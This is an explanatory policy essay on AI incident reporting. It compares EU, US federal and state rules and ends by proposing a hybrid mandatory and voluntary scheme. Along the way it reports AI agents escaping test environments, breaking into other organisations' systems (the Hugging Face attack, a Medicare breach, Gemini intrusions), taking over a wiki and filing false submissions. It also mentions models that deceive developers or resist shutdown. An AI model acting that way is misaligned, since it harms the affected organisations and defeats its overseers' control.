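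However, the European Commission's non-binding guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. That deadline suggests that such a breach can count as a serious incident.

The AI Office did not treat the report as a courtesy. By late November it had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

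OpenAI has also sent the Commission a report that fits the definition even less well. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with messages. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about this, but would not say when the report arrived or which article of the law it came under. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) suggests two reasons for filing anyway. The code of practice states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just said publicly that it needed to disclose more, so using a narrow reading of the law to avoid reporting would have looked bad.

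The code already has something like a lower tier for near misses, which companies have to learn from but don't have to report to anyone. Near misses aren't in the AI Act, but Hennis counts three places in the code where companies have to take them into account, for example when deciding whether their safety framework still works.

The investigation could make other companies more or less likely to report incidents. If the AI Office pursues only developers that file inadequate reports, cautious lawyers will advise against filing in doubtful cases. If it also pursues developers that file nothing, staying silent will be riskier than reporting.

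### Which federal rules are binding?

Washington has produced several documents on AI incidents since July, but none of them creates an enforceable duty to report.

| Measure | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A bill, not law |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September | Four layers of controls and audits | Commitment by six companies |
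| Super Intelligence Force statement, October | Immediate disclosure of incidents | "Not optional", but no stated penalty |
| Emil Michael's assignment | Design of a federal reporting process | An assignment, not a rule |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices, October | Notice to affected parties, government and the public | Voluntary |
| Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Disclosure within four business days of cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors | Binding on publicly traded companies |

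Fischer and Presta list OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia as signatories of the Accord, which they treat as self-governance. The signatories are under real pressure to keep their promises, because a company that broke one would embarrass itself in front of an administration that also buys AI systems. But a company under this kind of pressure can't look up what it must report or by when, and it can't appeal to a court if officials change their minds.

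California law could make federal guidance binding. SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal document instead, but would violate state law if it didn't comply. The October practices would probably need firmer deadlines to qualify.

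The FRONTIER Act would change the most. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. Three of the four triggers in its definition of a critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to elicit deception, and loss of control of a model. Read literally, "loss of control" would cover any agent that escaped its test environment.

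The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting, so a developer would have one definition and one deadline to follow. But the new Commerce Department official who received the reports would have no power to demand documents or question staff. The bill provides no money for the office and no protection for whistleblowers. It will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Arguments for a mandate

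The main advantage of a mandate is that it applies to companies that would rather not disclose incidents. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed agents escaping, and cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had no such incidents. Meta and Google turned out to have had some.

A legal deadline would also have shortened some of the delays. If the law had set a 72-hour limit and a reporting threshold low enough to include the Medicare breach, an Australian official would have known about the breach by 15 August instead of 10 September, though OpenAI would have taken just as long to notice it.

 

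A company that volunteers to be investigated can also set the terms, as OpenAI did for METR. Even where reporting is compulsory, someone needs the power to check the report. GovAI points out that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation of a serious incident. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but these cover whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not why a particular incident happened.

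An investigating body also needs a secure legal basis. The US government created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major cyberattacks. The board operated under an executive order rather than a statute and had no subpoena power. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

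GovAI's September brief has seven recommendations for state and EU rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an agent's actions to its operator.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
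6. Try out safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would matter most for incidents like those of 2026, since the Hugging Face attack and the Gemini intrusions both happened during tests. Tracing and data preservation would make a mandate enforceable, because a regulator can't punish a company for hiding an incident if nobody can tell whose agent was responsible or if the logs no longer exist. The last two recommendations would suit a voluntary scheme just as well.

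The most contentious proposal is a legal duty to report every near miss. It would cover a vast number of blocked connections and failed escapes, and companies would risk a fine if they misjudged which ones counted.

California has shown that a government can act on an incident without a report. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In November Bonta sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face attack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. He sued even though the attack was too minor to report under state law. But the state can use subpoenas and lawsuits to get evidence only about incidents it already knows about.

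### Arguments against a broad mandate

The Frontier Model Forum argues that vague definitions lead companies to interpret the same duty differently, so nobody can compare their reports. The FRONTIER Act's term "loss of control" is vague enough that one developer might report every agent that reached the internet, and another only those that resisted being shut down. California's law is narrow, but its wording on deception is also vague.

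The Forum's worry about noise from minor reports is realistic. If every agent that escaped its test environment required its own report within 72 hours, a small office could spend most of its time filing them. The Forum also points out that a mandate doesn't create the staff to respond.

Defensive reporting is a subtler danger. If a deadline requires a company to explain an incident before it knows the cause, the Forum expects reports to be premature and unreliable. A company that fears a lawsuit may also have its lawyers remove everything the law doesn't strictly require. Legislators can deal with the first problem by asking only for basic facts at the start, as California does. The second is harder to solve because the useful part of a report is often something no law can specify in advance, such as an engineer's account of why an alert seemed unimportant.

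The Forum's most serious warning is that companies will share less with one another if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The duty depends on the event, not on whether the company tells its peers, but a message to other developers could prove when the company knew. Under New York's rule, an engineer who writes "our agent may have got out last night" might have started the company's 72-hour deadline for reporting. A company could therefore tell its engineers not to write such messages.

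That argument supports changing the rule more strongly than it supports having no mandate. Legislators could provide that a message sent through a recognised safety exchange doesn't trigger the reporting deadline and can't be used as evidence of late reporting. The company would still have to report what its own investigation established. The protection would need limits, because a company could otherwise shield every awkward fact by sending it through the exchange first.

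Matias and Zhang say New York's law gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose making reporting less burdensome, but that wouldn't persuade companies that fear the consequences.

### Do mandates reduce voluntary reporting?

No study seems to have isolated how a mandate affects voluntary reporting, in AI or any other industry. The evidence comes from reporting systems in which several things changed at once.

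In 2001 Denmark made it compulsory for air traffic controllers to report certain safety events and allowed the authorities to punish them for staying silent. In return, it promised confidentiality and immunity for what they reported. Naviair, the company that employs the controllers, received about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. This shows that a mandate needn't make people less candid if those who report are protected. The protections probably caused much of the increase, so the case doesn't show that a mandate alone would raise reporting.

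Mandatory and voluntary reporting can coexist, as they have for decades in US aviation. Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents immediately, while NASA's voluntary scheme takes reports on less serious events. A pilot's report to NASA about a near miss doesn't trigger an accident investigation. The EU combines both kinds in one regulation, which requires aviation staff to report listed events within 72 hours and their employers to run a voluntary system for other events.

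Combining mandatory and voluntary reporting can discourage candor. A 2017 court ruling gave Florida hospitals less reason to write candid incident reports, because they used the same document for both systems and only the weaker protection applied.

In 2026, OpenAI filed two reports in Europe that it may not have been required to file. This is slight evidence that a mandate can encourage companies to report more than it requires. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny at the time, and one company's choices can't show how others would behave.

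This suggests that the Forum's fear is justified when a voluntary report can easily become evidence under the mandatory system, and much less justified when the law keeps the two systems separate.

### A hybrid system

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining three kinds of reporting. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency. Individuals and groups could voluntarily report incidents that this requirement didn't cover. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have an easy way to report what they had seen. All three kinds of reporting would use the same basic categories, and an independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents.

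Dixon and Frase support a hybrid of mandatory and voluntary reporting with lessons from other industries. They point out that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. But federal inspectors who studied hospitals found large gaps in mandatory reporting as well. The better argument for a hybrid is that each kind of reporting can catch incidents that the other misses. A mandate reaches companies that would otherwise stay silent, but it covers only events that legislators anticipated. Anyone willing to report a different kind of event could still do so through a voluntary channel.

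SB 53 already has a small voluntary component. It encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites the public to report critical safety incidents confidentially. Both use the same high threshold as the mandate, so neither invites reports of near misses. The state must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

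A hybrid needs a mandatory trigger that is clear and low enough to be useful. One candidate, similar to the rule in the draft SAFE scheme, is an AI agent entering someone else's computer system without authorisation. Staff can usually tell from logs whether this has happened, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The table shows how this trigger, the existing definition and the proposed federal definition apply to the events of 2026.

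| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act's "loss of control" | Unauthorised entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No, according to California | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare breach | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| Gemini and three companies | Probably not | Unclear, since Google says the model stopped | Yes |
| Visa forms | No | Unclear | Probably not, since anyone can use the website |
| False police tip | No | Unclear | No |

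The trigger for unauthorised entry covers the three intrusions but not the two false submissions. Legislators could add a trigger for false statements to public authorities, but no list will cover every kind of incident. Voluntary reports can reveal the kinds that are missing, and a regulator could add one to the mandatory list once several companies had reported it.

The duty to report should fall on whoever was running the agent, including testing contractors. The state laws apply only to developers, so they would not have required Irregular to report anything, even though it knew about incidents involving several companies' models.

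Below the threshold, a voluntary channel would still collect failed attempts, such as the database attack that Trajectory Labs' agents tried on Epoch AI's website. It would also take reports of flaws that outside researchers find and of incidents involving open models whose developers have no logs. Above the threshold, a company would send the regulator the basic facts within 72 hours and could later voluntarily give a neutral body its engineers' full explanation. A safe harbour would protect that explanation but not the conduct it described, and the regulator could still investigate the incident with its own powers.
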